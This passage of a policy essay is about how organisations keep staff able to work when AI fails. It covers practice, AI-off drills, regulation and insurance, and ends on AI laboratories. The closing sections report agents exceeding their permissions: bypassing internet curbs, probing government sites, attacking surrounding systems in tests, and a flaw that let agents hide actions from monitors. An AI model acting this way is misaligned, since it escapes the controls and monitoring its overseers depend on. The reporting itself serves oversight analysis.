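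The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives more detailed advice. It encourages pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and possibly whole flights. It recommends against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. Instead, the captain should weigh the weather, traffic and tiredness on each flight. That is sensible, since a pilot short of hours at the end of the month might otherwise fly by hand in poor conditions to meet the quota. But an airline without a quota still needs to record how much manual flying its pilots do, or it won't know, as auditors found with the industry in 2016. Offices can keep such a record more easily, because their software can log which cases a person decided without AI.

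### Simulators and deliberate practice

A simulator lets people practice without risk to passengers or customers, and it can produce an emergency on demand. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Simulations as a mode of clinical training in healthcare professions* reports that McGaghie and colleagues (2011) compared traditional clinical teaching with simulation that used *deliberate practice*, and found that simulation was better for acquiring specific skills. *Simulation-Based Mastery Learning with Deliberate Practice Improves Clinical Performance in Spinal Anesthesia* lists the elements of deliberate practice as motivated learners, clear objectives, precise measurement, focused repetition and immediate feedback.

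That study also shows why some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. One group of trainees had only the ordinary curriculum, and the other had deliberate practice as well. Walsh (2014), in *Comment on "Simulation-Based Mastery Learning with Deliberate Practice"*, objects that people who get more good teaching will naturally do better. A fairer test would give both groups the same amount of training time. *The Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Versus Patient‐Based Clinical Education in Nursing* includes three studies that compared whole courses using more simulation with whole courses using less. Two found similar results, and the third found better results with more simulation.

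This research mostly covers people learning a skill for the first time. It supports using simulators for the insurer's three newcomers, but it doesn't show that a simulator can keep a veteran's skill from fading.

Training is also weaker when the exercises are familiar. In a 2013 study summarized by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, NASA researchers tested pilots on abnormal events, presented both in the predictable way airlines use in training and less predictably. They concluded that responses learned in training may not carry over well to real flights. They recommended switching off the automation during training so that pilots learn to recognize a problem before an alert points it out.

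For the insurer, a simulator could be as simple as a folder of closed claims with the AI's decision hidden. Reviewers would decide each claim and then immediately see the correct answer. Someone would first have to check the answers, since the insurer's files still contain the misread water-damage claims.

### Short and frequent refreshers

Many nurses learn cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and breaths that keep a person alive after the heart stops, but seldom use it. CPR is also easy to test on a manikin, so researchers have measured how the skill fades.

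*CPR Training for Nurses* (Mokhtari Nori, Saghafinia and colleagues, 2012) followed 112 nurses through a four-hour course. Their average score rose from 10.7 to 17.8 on a scale of 1 to 20, then fell to 15.3 after ten weeks, a loss of over a third of the gain. The spread of the scores also more than doubled, so some nurses had forgotten far more than average. An organization that looks only at its team's average could miss a large loss of skill in the person on duty when the AI fails.

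*Knowledge and psychomotor skills of nursing students in North Cyprus* found a steeper decline. One month after training, 89 percent of the students pressed to the correct depth, and six months later 50 percent did. The share who could give the correct depth on a written test fell less, from 86 to 69 percent, which is a reason to distrust quizzes as a measure of readiness. The result is also a partial exception to the pattern in which physical skills outlast mental ones, though these students were beginners who had had only one lesson.

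Repeating the training often seems to help. *Advanced Clinical Neonatal Nursing Students' Transfer of Performance* reports that Anderson and colleagues found that nurses who practiced on a manikin every month performed better than those who practiced every three, six or twelve months. The monthly group also practiced more in total, so the benefit may come from the amount of practice as well as its timing.

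The sessions can be very short. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of refresher training in resuscitating children, found signs that two minutes of training a month could improve performance and make the skill last longer. Studies with less frequent sessions had mixed results. The review found no agreement on the best interval and no direct link to patients' survival. According to the review, frequent sessions also cost more and can lead many people to drop out.

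Two minutes is enough to practice a short physical routine that varies little, but the insurer's veterans currently need about 1.6 hours for a single claim. The insurer could still use short exercises for parts of the job. For example, a reviewer might spend 20 minutes a week judging a dozen repair estimates and checking her answers. That would help her spot an inflated bill, but it wouldn't help her remember every step of a claim from the first call to the payment.

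### Keeping some ordinary work unaided

People can also practice on the job. With *rotation*, each person takes a turn doing the work without AI, perhaps for one week a quarter. In an *AI-free session*, everyone works without it for a set hour or day.

The Polish colonoscopy study was an accidental test of AI-free sessions. After they began using AI, doctors still performed almost half of their examinations without it, which is far more practice than most organizations would pay for, but their unaided detection rate fell. The AI may not have caused the fall, for the reasons given earlier, but if it did, even this much unaided work did not prevent it.

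One possible explanation is that the unaided days lacked the feedback that deliberate practice requires. A doctor who overlooks a growth usually doesn't find out the same day. Another is that the days were too scattered for doctors to stop waiting for the AI's marks. The Norwegian doctors, who lost their AI permanently, performed about as well without it as they had before. This might mean that an unaided week works better than an occasional unaided day, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

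In *judgment-first work*, the reviewer records a decision before the software shows the AI's. A programmer could do the same by writing down the likely cause of a bug before asking an AI assistant. The reviewer gets practice and quick feedback, and the insurer gets a record of how the reviewer performs without AI. The AI can still correct a mistake before it reaches the customer.

Research on imperfect decision aids gives a good reason to change the order of work instead of telling people to be careful. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, found that even experts missed problems the aid failed to flag and followed its wrong advice, and that neither training nor instructions prevented this.

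The evidence for judgment-first work is indirect. Bastani's students kept learning when they had to attempt the problems themselves, but the material was new to them, so the experiment doesn't show whether attempting the work first preserves a skill someone already has. Reviewers may also enter a careless first answer if they know the AI will correct it. The insurer could discourage this by scoring the first answers. It would also have to check a sample of them independently, because a reviewer who assumes the AI's decisions are correct will learn its mistakes.

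The table estimates what each method would cost the insurer for one veteran, at 1.6 hours a claim and 40 hours a week.

| Method | Time each month | What it keeps in use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten live claims by hand | 16 hours | The whole job | Correlation between recent practice and performance in pilots |
| Ten closed claims with known answers | 16 hours, with no claims settled | Judgment, including on rare cases | Comparative studies in medicine, mostly of learners |
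| A 20-minute exercise each week | 1.5 hours | One part of the job | Tests of resuscitation, a short physical routine |
| One unaided week a quarter | 13 hours | The whole job and its tools | Indirect, from doctors who stopped using AI |
| One AI-free day a month | 8 hours | The whole job and its tools | Discouraging but uncertain, from Poland |
| Judging ten claims before seeing the AI's decision | 16 hours, less the checking it replaces | Judgment, but not working without the tools | An experiment with students learning new material |

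The short weekly exercise costs little enough to try without better evidence. Having staff judge a claim before they see the AI's answer would suit the insurer for urgent claims, where an error hurts a family. But this leaves the AI switched on, so staff also need to do some work with it off to check that the payment screen and the price lists still function.

### How to build an AI-off drill

Practice keeps individuals able to do the work without AI, and a drill tests whether the organization can operate that way. The Effective Altruism Forum proposal that each chemical plant prove it could operate for 72 hours without AI describes most of what a drill needs.

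It begins with a **trigger**, a sign agreed in advance that staff should stop relying on the AI. The proposed triggers include faults in the AI, such as corrupted inputs or commands that swing back and forth, as well as approaching a safety limit and an operator's mere suspicion that something is wrong. At the insurer, a trigger might be a sudden jump in the average payment. The drill should present the team with the sign and measure how long it takes anyone to act. If a manager opens the drill by announcing that the AI is off, the team doesn't practice deciding to stop relying on it, which is the decision containment depends on.

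The drill should then test authority by leaving the decision to the people who would make it in a real emergency. Security staff investigate what went wrong, but under the proposal they can't veto an urgent safety decision. The insurer could run a drill on a Friday evening with its directors out of reach, to see whether the team leader feels free to make the switch.

Next, someone has to list the AI tools that the drill will remove. Some may be easy to overlook, such as those that run the office's search box, translate customers' letters or write the summary at the top of each file. Staff should also stop using their own chatbots during the drill. A drill that simulates a failure affecting several suppliers has to remove the backup model too.

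The main measurement is the **time to safe manual control**, or how long people take to bring the operation within set limits and hold it there without AI. The proposal suggests a target of 30 minutes for a chemical unit. For the insurer, the equivalent would be the time until the team settles urgent claims as fast as they arrive. At 150 urgent claims a week, 60 would arrive during a two-day drill. The team can now handle about 50 in two days, so it would fail. With newcomers who had practiced, it could handle 62 and would just pass.

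The team could also work fast enough to pass the drill and still leave out a step. AccComp's accountants worked in Excel for months before anyone noticed the missing entries, so they would have passed a 72-hour drill. One way to catch such omissions is to have the AI process the same claims during the drill, with its decisions hidden from the team. Comparing its decisions with the team's afterwards would show whether people had forgotten a step, such as checking for duplicate claims. Someone would still need to investigate the differences, because the AI may be wrong.

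The AI should return in stages. Under the proposal, the plant must find the cause of the fault and test the data and the model before restoring the AI's authority. The AI then only gives advice while people keep running the unit and compare its suggestions with their own decisions. Managers check whether people can still correctly disagree with it. After a containment, the insurer might let its system settle small claims for a week before giving it access to larger payments.

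The proposal's example exercise is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how a real plant would perform. The proposal also gives no calculation for its 72-hour figure. Seventy-two hours would cover most outages, but it is far shorter than the insurer's three-week target, and a containment could last longer than three weeks. A drill of two or three days can't show how people would cope in the third week, when they are tired and ordinary claims have piled up. The insurer can estimate the backlog from the drill's results, but it would have to guess how tired people would be.

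An advantage of the proposal is that it sets a standard a plant can fail. It suggests tracking how long people take to regain control, how many errors they make without AI, and what share of staff have taken part in a drill. The insurer should also record newcomers' results separately from veterans'.

### What practice costs the people served

Practice on live cases can mean worse service for the people involved. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors' detection rate was about three percentage points lower after they lost the AI than while they had it. If the gap reflects the AI's help, a day without AI would mean that doctors detect polyps in about three fewer patients out of every 100. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but a hospital that schedules such days should still be able to justify them to the patients who come in then.

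A full live drill at the insurer would hold up about 400 claims over two days, and the team would settle only 50 of them. Most of the rest could wait until the AI came back on the third day. The insurer could reduce the harm further by switching off the AI only for urgent claims and having it check the team's decisions before payment. But each safeguard also makes the drill less realistic. A team that knows the AI will catch its errors may work faster and take more risks.

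Choosing only easy cases protects customers but can defeat the purpose of practice. The airline that confined manual flying to "low-threat" conditions ended up doing hardly any of it. If the insurer let people practice only on stolen bicycle claims, they would be no better prepared for a flooded house. Closed files are safer for practicing the claims that matter most, and the insurer can use live claims where a mistake is easy to reverse.

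Practice also takes staff away from other work. *Assessment of nurses' cardiopulmonary resuscitation knowledge and skills within three district hospitals*, a study from Botswana, shortened its training from the usual full day to an hour and a half so that nurses could return to their patients. A reserve also needs continual training, partly because people leave. By the study's retest six months later, 69 of the nurses had moved to other hospitals or left for private employers.

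Drills can also be too easy to show whether people have kept their skills. Hospitals make CPR training mandatory, yet healthcare professionals frequently fall short of the standards in major guidelines, according to *Effects of deliberate practice at different training frequencies on long-term retention*. The FAA warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It suggests adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without a flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

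The insurer can make its own drills harder by choosing the date at random, leaving out the strongest veteran, and adding claims with missing documents. If the team passes comfortably, the next drill should last longer or include more claims, until the insurer finds the team's limit.

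## Who can be made to pay for readiness?

The insurer's drills cost more as they get harder, and the manager who pays for them can cancel them at the next budget meeting. Reactor operators and airline pilots keep practicing even when budgets are tight because they lose the right to do their jobs if they stop, but no such rule covers the insurer's reviewers. Their fallback would be safer from cuts if a law required it, if someone outside the firm paid for it, or if neglecting it cost the firm money every year.

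The usual objection to such arrangements is that they produce paperwork rather than competence. When a manager must prove that reviewers are competent, it is cheaper to collect training certificates than to let the reviewers settle claims by hand, and an inspector who sees only the certificates can't tell whether the reviewers could do the work themselves. The objection is much weaker where someone watches them work with the AI off.

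### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score loan applications. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override their output and stop them. A bank could meet these requirements with staff who know when to stop its credit-scoring system but not how to assess a loan without it.

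The article comes closest to requiring unaided skill in its rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, so someone must still be able to compare two faces. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration and border work if they consider it disproportionate.

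The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", but sets no test of competence. They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act can therefore require a bank to suspend its AI without requiring that the bank still be able to assess loans.

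*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to faults. It mentions backup plans only as one optional way to achieve this, and the backup could be a second AI system.

None of these duties applies yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them shortly before most were due to start. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Even then, the duties would probably not apply to the home insurer, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not home insurance claims.

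Since January 2025, financial firms in the EU, including insurers, have had to follow a stricter law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). It covers their dependence on outside technology suppliers, which would normally include a company that rents them an AI model. Article 28 requires firms to be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business or harming their service to clients (Springlex, 2022). They must identify alternatives, test their exit plans sufficiently and review them periodically. *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans* (Springlex, 2024) is more detailed and requires tests of continuity plans to assess whether the firm can keep its critical functions going.

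Unlike the AI Act, DORA therefore requires firms to test their ability to keep operating, but it does not require that people do the work. The insurer could comply by moving its claims to another AI supplier in a test, without its reviewers settling any claims themselves.

FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* reports a claim by Copla that most financial institutions think a termination clause in the contract is enough. Copla warns that a service can be "perfectly legal to terminate and still be operationally immovable". The company sells compliance software and has an interest in finding such gaps, so its claim is weak evidence of how common they are. The distinction is still useful, because a firm needs a test to find out whether it can leave, even after a lawyer has spent an afternoon checking the clause.

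The most direct official warning about lost skills comes from nine security agencies in seven countries. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with its partners in December 2025, covers AI in the systems that run power stations, waterworks and factories. It warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. It advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to make sure every AI-enabled process can revert to older automation or manual control. It also says staff should learn to check the AI's output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

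But CISA and its partners describe all of this as voluntary and don't specify how much practice is needed. They also suggest that keeping people involved in the AI's decisions keeps them trained for an emergency. Bainbridge's argument is a reason to doubt this, because an operator who approves the AI's suggestions all year isn't practicing running the plant.

| Rule | Status | What it requires | Unaided human skill |
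|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | People who can supervise and stop the system | Not required, except to verify remote identification |
| AI Act, Article 15 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Resilience to faults, with backup plans optional | Not required |
| DORA | In force | Tested continuity and exit plans | Needed only if the firm's plan relies on it |
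| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Nothing | Recommended, without a test |

A regulator could close most of the gap in DORA by requiring firms to run one of the tests with every AI system off. Each firm would still choose its own minimum service and might set it very low to be sure of passing, so the regulator would have to approve that minimum as well as the test.

### Paying for an ability that is rarely used

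When the law requires a firm to maintain readiness, the firm pays for it. On electricity grids, by contrast, the people who benefit from an emergency ability pay for it every year.

Most large power plants need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. If a whole grid goes dead, these plants cannot restart by themselves, but a few others can, typically hydroelectric stations or gas turbines with their own diesel generators. In a process called a *black start*, operators start one of these plants first and send its power down a line to a larger plant, which then helps to start others. They reconnect customers in small blocks so that demand never exceeds supply.

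The ordinary electricity market pays a plant for the power it sells, which gives the owner no reason to maintain this ability, so grid operators buy it separately. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., spent roughly 65 million dollars a year on it around 2020, or about a dollar for each person it served. Electricity customers pay for it through their network charges, and plant owners receive the money even in years when the ability isn't needed. A plant that scrapped the equipment would lose this income, which gives its manager a financial reason to keep it.

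PJM also requires each plant to pass a yearly test of starting without outside power. A plant that keeps failing stops receiving payments until it passes. The paperwork objection has little force here, because a plant can't pass the test with good documents alone.

But a test on a mild day may not predict performance in a crisis. In February 2021, extreme cold brought the Texas grid within minutes of a complete collapse. Most of the plants under contract to restart the grid had outages or other trouble at some point during the freeze. This was a common-mode failure, in which the cold that threatened the grid also impaired the plants meant to restart it.

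A similar contract could pay the insurer's team in proportion to the capacity it showed in an unannounced drill with the AI turned off. The full 300,000 dollars a year would require capacity for 150 urgent claims a week, so a team that settled them at a rate of 125 a week would earn 250,000 dollars. The contract would have to run for several years so that nobody could cancel it after one quiet year. It would also have to specify how quickly the team must start and, to discourage rushing, how accurate its decisions must be.

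Customers could fund the contract through a small levy on their premiums, to avoid weeks of unpaid hotel bills. The insurer receives about 52,000 claims a year. If one customer in 20 makes a claim each year, it has about a million customers, and the levy would be about 29 cents per customer.

Testing is the harder problem. An engineer can tell within minutes whether a turbine has started, but measuring a team's speed takes a drill of several days, and measuring its judgment with any precision takes hundreds of cases with known answers. A team could also cheat by consulting a chatbot on somebody's phone. Because people can leave soon after the team passes, the contract would need to require a new test when enough of the team had changed.

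### Sharing a reserve

Several insurers could share the cost of one team. US electric utilities already do something like this after storms, when they send repair crews to one another and the utility that asked for help pays the crews' costs. They need few idle crews because the visiting workers repair power lines at home every week.

Insurers that rely on AI would lack that advantage. If ten of them agreed to lend one another claims assessors but none kept its assessors' skills up, none would have a practised assessor to lend. The pool would need either a dedicated team or a rule that every member keep some assessors ready.

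A dedicated pool can save a lot of money when interruptions have separate causes. Suppose each of the ten insurers has a 5 percent chance a year of needing the team. The chance that three or more need it in the same year is about 1.2 percent, so two teams would nearly always be enough, at a fifth of the cost of ten. But if all ten rent the same AI model and have a 5 percent chance a year of losing it on the same day, two teams would leave eight insurers without help whenever that happened.

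Utilities met a version of this problem in 2012, when Hurricane Sandy hit so much of the US East Coast that neighboring utilities needed crews at the same time. Some help had to come from California, and the industry later set up a national process for allocating crews. Distant utilities could help because the storm hadn't damaged their own lines. In an AI outage, the equivalent of a distant utility is a member that uses a different AI supplier and a different data center.

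Regulators could also cause every member of the pool to need help at once. Under Article 42 of DORA, authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of a critical supplier's service until the supplier has dealt with known risks. They must give firms enough time to carry out their exit plans. But if ten insurers all named the same pool in their plans, and it could serve only two of them, the other eight would go without its help.

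Pool membership gives firms more reason to train. As Becker argued, a firm has little reason to pay for skills that employees can take to a competitor, but an assessor who moves to another member of the pool can still help their former employer in an emergency. Members also have a strong reason to check one another's readiness, because any of them may need the others' staff. They could require each member to pass a common drill before it can call for help, since signing an agreement doesn't ensure that a member's staff are ready.

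Retired staff, like those who helped Norsk Hydro after its cyberattack, could also serve as a reserve. They could receive a yearly retainer to stay available, much as British fire services pay on-call firefighters, who have other jobs and attend regular drills.

Six retired assessors working at the veterans' present speed could settle 150 claims a week for the insurer. If each settled ten practice claims a month at 1.6 hours a claim, the practice would take about a tenth of a full-time job each. Together that would cost 0.6 of a salary, a third of the 1.8 salaries that readiness costs with the insurer's present team. The retainers would be extra. The estimate assumes that all six answer the phone, which the insurer could check with an unannounced call-out.

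Retirees would be a good temporary solution, but in ten years some will be too old to help, and an insurer that has stopped training assessors will have no new retirees to replace them. The retainer would do more good if it also paid the retirees to teach the three newcomers.

### Liability and insurance

The law could instead make the firm pay for more of the harm when its service stops. In the earlier example, the fallback was worth its cost to the insurer only if the insurer bore at least $6 million of the $10 million loss. A rule that made it refund customers' hotel bills might raise its share from $5 million to $7 million. It would then have reason to keep the team even if no regulator required it to.

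Under liability, a firm owes money for the losses an interruption causes, such as hotel bills, and holding a certificate doesn't reduce what it owes. But a manager still has an 86 percent chance of seeing no interruption in three years, and the firm might be unable to pay when one comes.

Insurance can turn that rare loss into a yearly bill. Suppose the home insurer buys cover for the full 10 million dollars from a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. With a 5 percent annual risk and a 25 percent markup, the premium would be 625,000 dollars a year. If the reinsurer tested the fallback and charged almost nothing if it passed, the home insurer could spend 300,000 dollars on the fallback and save nearly 625,000 on the premium in the same year. Without such a test, the premium would be the same with or without a fallback, so the home insurer would save money by cutting the fallback.

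*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) studies how inspection affects a third party, the client. When AI writes every report, a client cannot tell from a well-written one whether the provider employs anyone who can catch the AI's mistakes. A provider with skilled people can distinguish itself by promising to pay damages for mistakes it misses, because it expects to pay less often than a provider without them that makes the same promise.

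In the paper's scenario, the AI fails on a quarter of jobs. A competent provider catches 84 percent of the failures and an imitator catches 17 percent. The client can prove 60 percent of the failures that a provider misses. If each provider guarantees to pay the client 1,000 dollars per proven failure, the competent provider expects to pay about 24 dollars a job and the imitator about 124. If clients pay an extra 60 dollars a job for the guarantee, the competent provider gains and the imitator loses, so only the competent one offers it.

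If an insurer takes over 60 percent of the promised damages and never inspects its customers, it charges both providers the same premium. The only remaining difference between them comes from the 40 percent they would pay themselves, so the 100 dollar gap shrinks to 40 dollars. With insurance, the provider can promise damages two and a half times as large, but this only brings the gap back to 100 dollars, so the imitator is no easier to deter than it was without insurance.

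In general, the greatest difference in cost that a guarantee can create between the two providers is proportional to

W + (1 + λ)qK

where W is the provider's own capital, K the insurer's, λ the insurer's markup, and q the probability that an inspection reveals which kind of provider it is. With no inspection, q is zero and the insurer's capital drops out. In the scenario, W is 1.2, K is 1.8 and λ is 0.25, so the total is 1.2 without inspection and 3.45 with perfect inspection.

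An insurer that can't tell its customers apart may charge them all a premium based on the average for the profession, so competent providers overpay. An insurer acting alone chooses not to inspect, because inspection costs money and ends the overcharge. Bauer therefore recommends a standard for documenting how closely an insurer inspects, so that providers who want inspection can pay for it. The scenario gives this only modest support, because the best value of q, counting the benefits to clients, is 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure depends on an invented inspection cost.

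Insurance can also weaken the reason to maintain skill. In the scenario, moving part of the promise to an insurer that charges the professional average and never inspects reduces the reward for competence about 11 times as much as moving it to one that inspects perfectly. Better AI makes the problem worse, and insurance cannot fix that. If AI leaves fewer mistakes that only a skilled person would catch, the two providers become harder to tell apart, and a guarantee is worth its administrative cost only on the largest jobs.

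This is a theoretical working paper by a single author at a compliance firm, a business that might gain from more inspection. None of the scenario's values is an estimate. The model also shows only that a guarantee can separate the two kinds of provider, since in some of the same conditions neither offers one. Bauer proposes a test, which nobody has run yet, using the exclusions for generative AI that US liability policies began to carry in January 2026. Firms whose insurers inspect should end up guaranteeing a narrower range of jobs, while firms whose insurers don't should lose only their largest ones.

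The paperwork objection also applies to the inspection. In the paper, insurers would audit training logs, staffing rosters and drills, but a firm could keep perfect logs of training that taught very little. Also, the skill in the model is the ability to catch the AI's mistakes, which is different from the ability to work without it. To price a fallback, the reinsurer would have to send someone to watch a drill with the AI turned off and base the premium on the result.

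## Can an AI developer switch off its own models and keep working?

For an inspector to watch a drill like that at an AI laboratory, its engineers would have to stop using the tools that write most of their code. AI developers are the hardest case for a human fallback, because the model they need to contain may be the one they would normally use to find out what went wrong.

### How much of the work the models do

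The figures come from the companies that sell the models. Google reported in April 2026 that AI produced 75 percent of its new code. Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, and later that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind that last figure.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total working time had been less than the humans'. The median researcher's daily agent use would have cost a customer more than $600. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all OpenAI employees use Codex, the company's agent. Constantin points out in *OpenAI says 98% of its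 employees now use Codex agents* (2026) that every figure comes from OpenAI.

These numbers don't measure how much work would be lost if the agents were switched off. If a day of agent work were worth as much as a day of human work, OpenAI's researchers would be left with one day's work out of every 4.1, or about 24 percent of normal. The loss would probably be smaller, because researchers had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and OpenAI doubts that research as a whole has sped up as much as its measures of agent use suggest. Agents also do very little of the high-level planning, so researchers would still know what to work on without them.

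Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026 because agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. It makes sense to end sessions that no one attends, but these also put researchers in contact with the people who understood the company's systems. Researchers will need to know whom to ask for help if their agents are switched off.

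### What the developers switched off

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their own models after agents had gone beyond what they were allowed to do.

| Developer and date of announcement | What it stopped | When the work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 July | Staff use of a model built for very long tasks | Several weeks before the announcement, with limited access |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks, though the largest run waited until 28 August |
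| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | After several weeks, for the training environments |
| OpenAI, 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 1 October |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the July case. The company had given only limited access to the model before the pause, and it restored that access after adding new tests and closer monitoring. The post doesn't cover how long the pause lasted or what staff used in the meantime.

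The August announcement concerned reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company responded to the Hugging Face break-in by stopping its frontier models from running code in its research clusters or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed each workload before letting it restart. OpenAI paused some of its training, but its researchers clearly kept using agents. The figure of 3.1 agent days for every human day dates from mid-August, and the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month.

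OpenAI also kept its computers busy when it restricted work on one of its own models. On 7 August it found signs that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it moved work on Astra into more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total, which shrank by only about 2 percent. They don't show how much the researchers learned, and OpenAI doesn't name the models that took Astra's place. Still, the shift resembles what happened to the programmers who lost Claude Fable 5 and carried on with Opus 4.8.

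OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not put a figure on the cost. It did say that its expanded monitoring, which is ongoing, uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the running models being monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and that on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

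OpenAI's September halt came closest to a real drill in working without AI. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's decision to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model, so the halt would have disabled any of the researchers' own agents that ran on those models.

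That pause ended on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI counts the pause as 11 days, which would mean it began on 20 September, the day of the incident that prompted it. But the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to halt training hours after a disclosure on 25 September, so the full halt probably lasted about six days.

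Those six days could have provided the best evidence so far on whether a laboratory can work without its strongest AI, but none of these news reports mentions how much OpenAI's researchers got done, or whether they switched to older models, wrote code by hand or waited.

### Using AI to get the AI back

OpenAI did use AI for one important job before it restarted, which was to have teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and the company fixed them. It makes sense to test a barrier against the kind of system it has to hold, but this meant OpenAI was relying partly on AI to decide that its AI was safe to restart. Any weakness the agents missed or concealed could have stayed open. In August OpenAI wrote that it expected models soon to "drive most security work, including defending against other models".

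Outside reviewers are a partial check. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a weakness in a pilot review earlier in the year that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified this.

Going back to an older model carries its own risk. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 percent of runs. Astra, the newer and more capable model, never did. These are OpenAI's own results from a simulation, but they are a reason not to assume that going back one version would make a laboratory safer.

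People also have to be ready to stop a run. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In the September incident, the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left people unsure whether to stop it themselves. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard. The delay had nothing to do with anyone's ability to code. Business Standard doesn't give the alert's priority, so the 30-minute limit may not have applied.

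### What Anthropic's engineers noticed about themselves

In December 2025 Anthropic published *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, based on a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers and on 53 interviews. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, and some worried that their deeper technical skills were fading. One explained that an engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand learns how the system works by reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant to the bug. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer doesn't learn this. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators.

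The study calls a related difficulty the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well means supervising it, which requires the coding skills that heavy use may weaken.

Some engineers were not worried and saw AI as the latest in a long line of tools that let programmers ignore details their predecessors had to know. Others sometimes solved a problem by hand to stay sharp, even though they knew Claude could do it. These engineers each set and enforce their own minimum amount of practice, and as with the FAA's advice to pilots, the organization has no record of who practices.

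In the study, the company collected its own employees' opinions but did not test anyone's unaided skill. People can overestimate or underestimate their own abilities. I would still take the worry seriously, since it comes from people who know the tool well and have little obvious reason to exaggerate its drawbacks. Anthropic could find out more by having the same engineers fix a set of bugs without Claude every six months.

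### Code that no engineer fully understands

*Comprehension debt* builds up when a system changes faster than the people responsible for it can follow, until no one understands it well enough to diagnose an unfamiliar fault quickly. Agents can add to it by writing code faster than people can review it. A practice floor wouldn't fix this, because practice maintains engineers' general skills but doesn't teach them how a particular system works. As remedies, one executive suggested to Hindustan Times naming a person accountable for every change an agent makes, recording design choices, and reviewing work more closely where a mistake could do more damage.

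The newspaper used the term to discuss a Microsoft outage that began on 12 November 2026, when the company had not yet published the cause. Microsoft has since said that the outage had nothing to do with AI, and International Business Times UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that the company specifically ruled out AI agents. The case shows how long a diagnosis can take when the cause is old and obscure, but it is therefore not evidence that AI-written code is harder to repair.

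Microsoft's email service and the products that depend on it were down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). A July fix for the gateway servers that direct network traffic had introduced a defect, which caused no trouble for more than three months. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) says testing missed the defect because it was worse on machines with more processor cores, and the tests had mostly used machines with fewer. In November, Microsoft moved traffic from Teams, its meeting and chat service, onto the same gateways while about 14 percent of their capacity was out of service. Servers began to fail, and their traffic overloaded the rest. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding.

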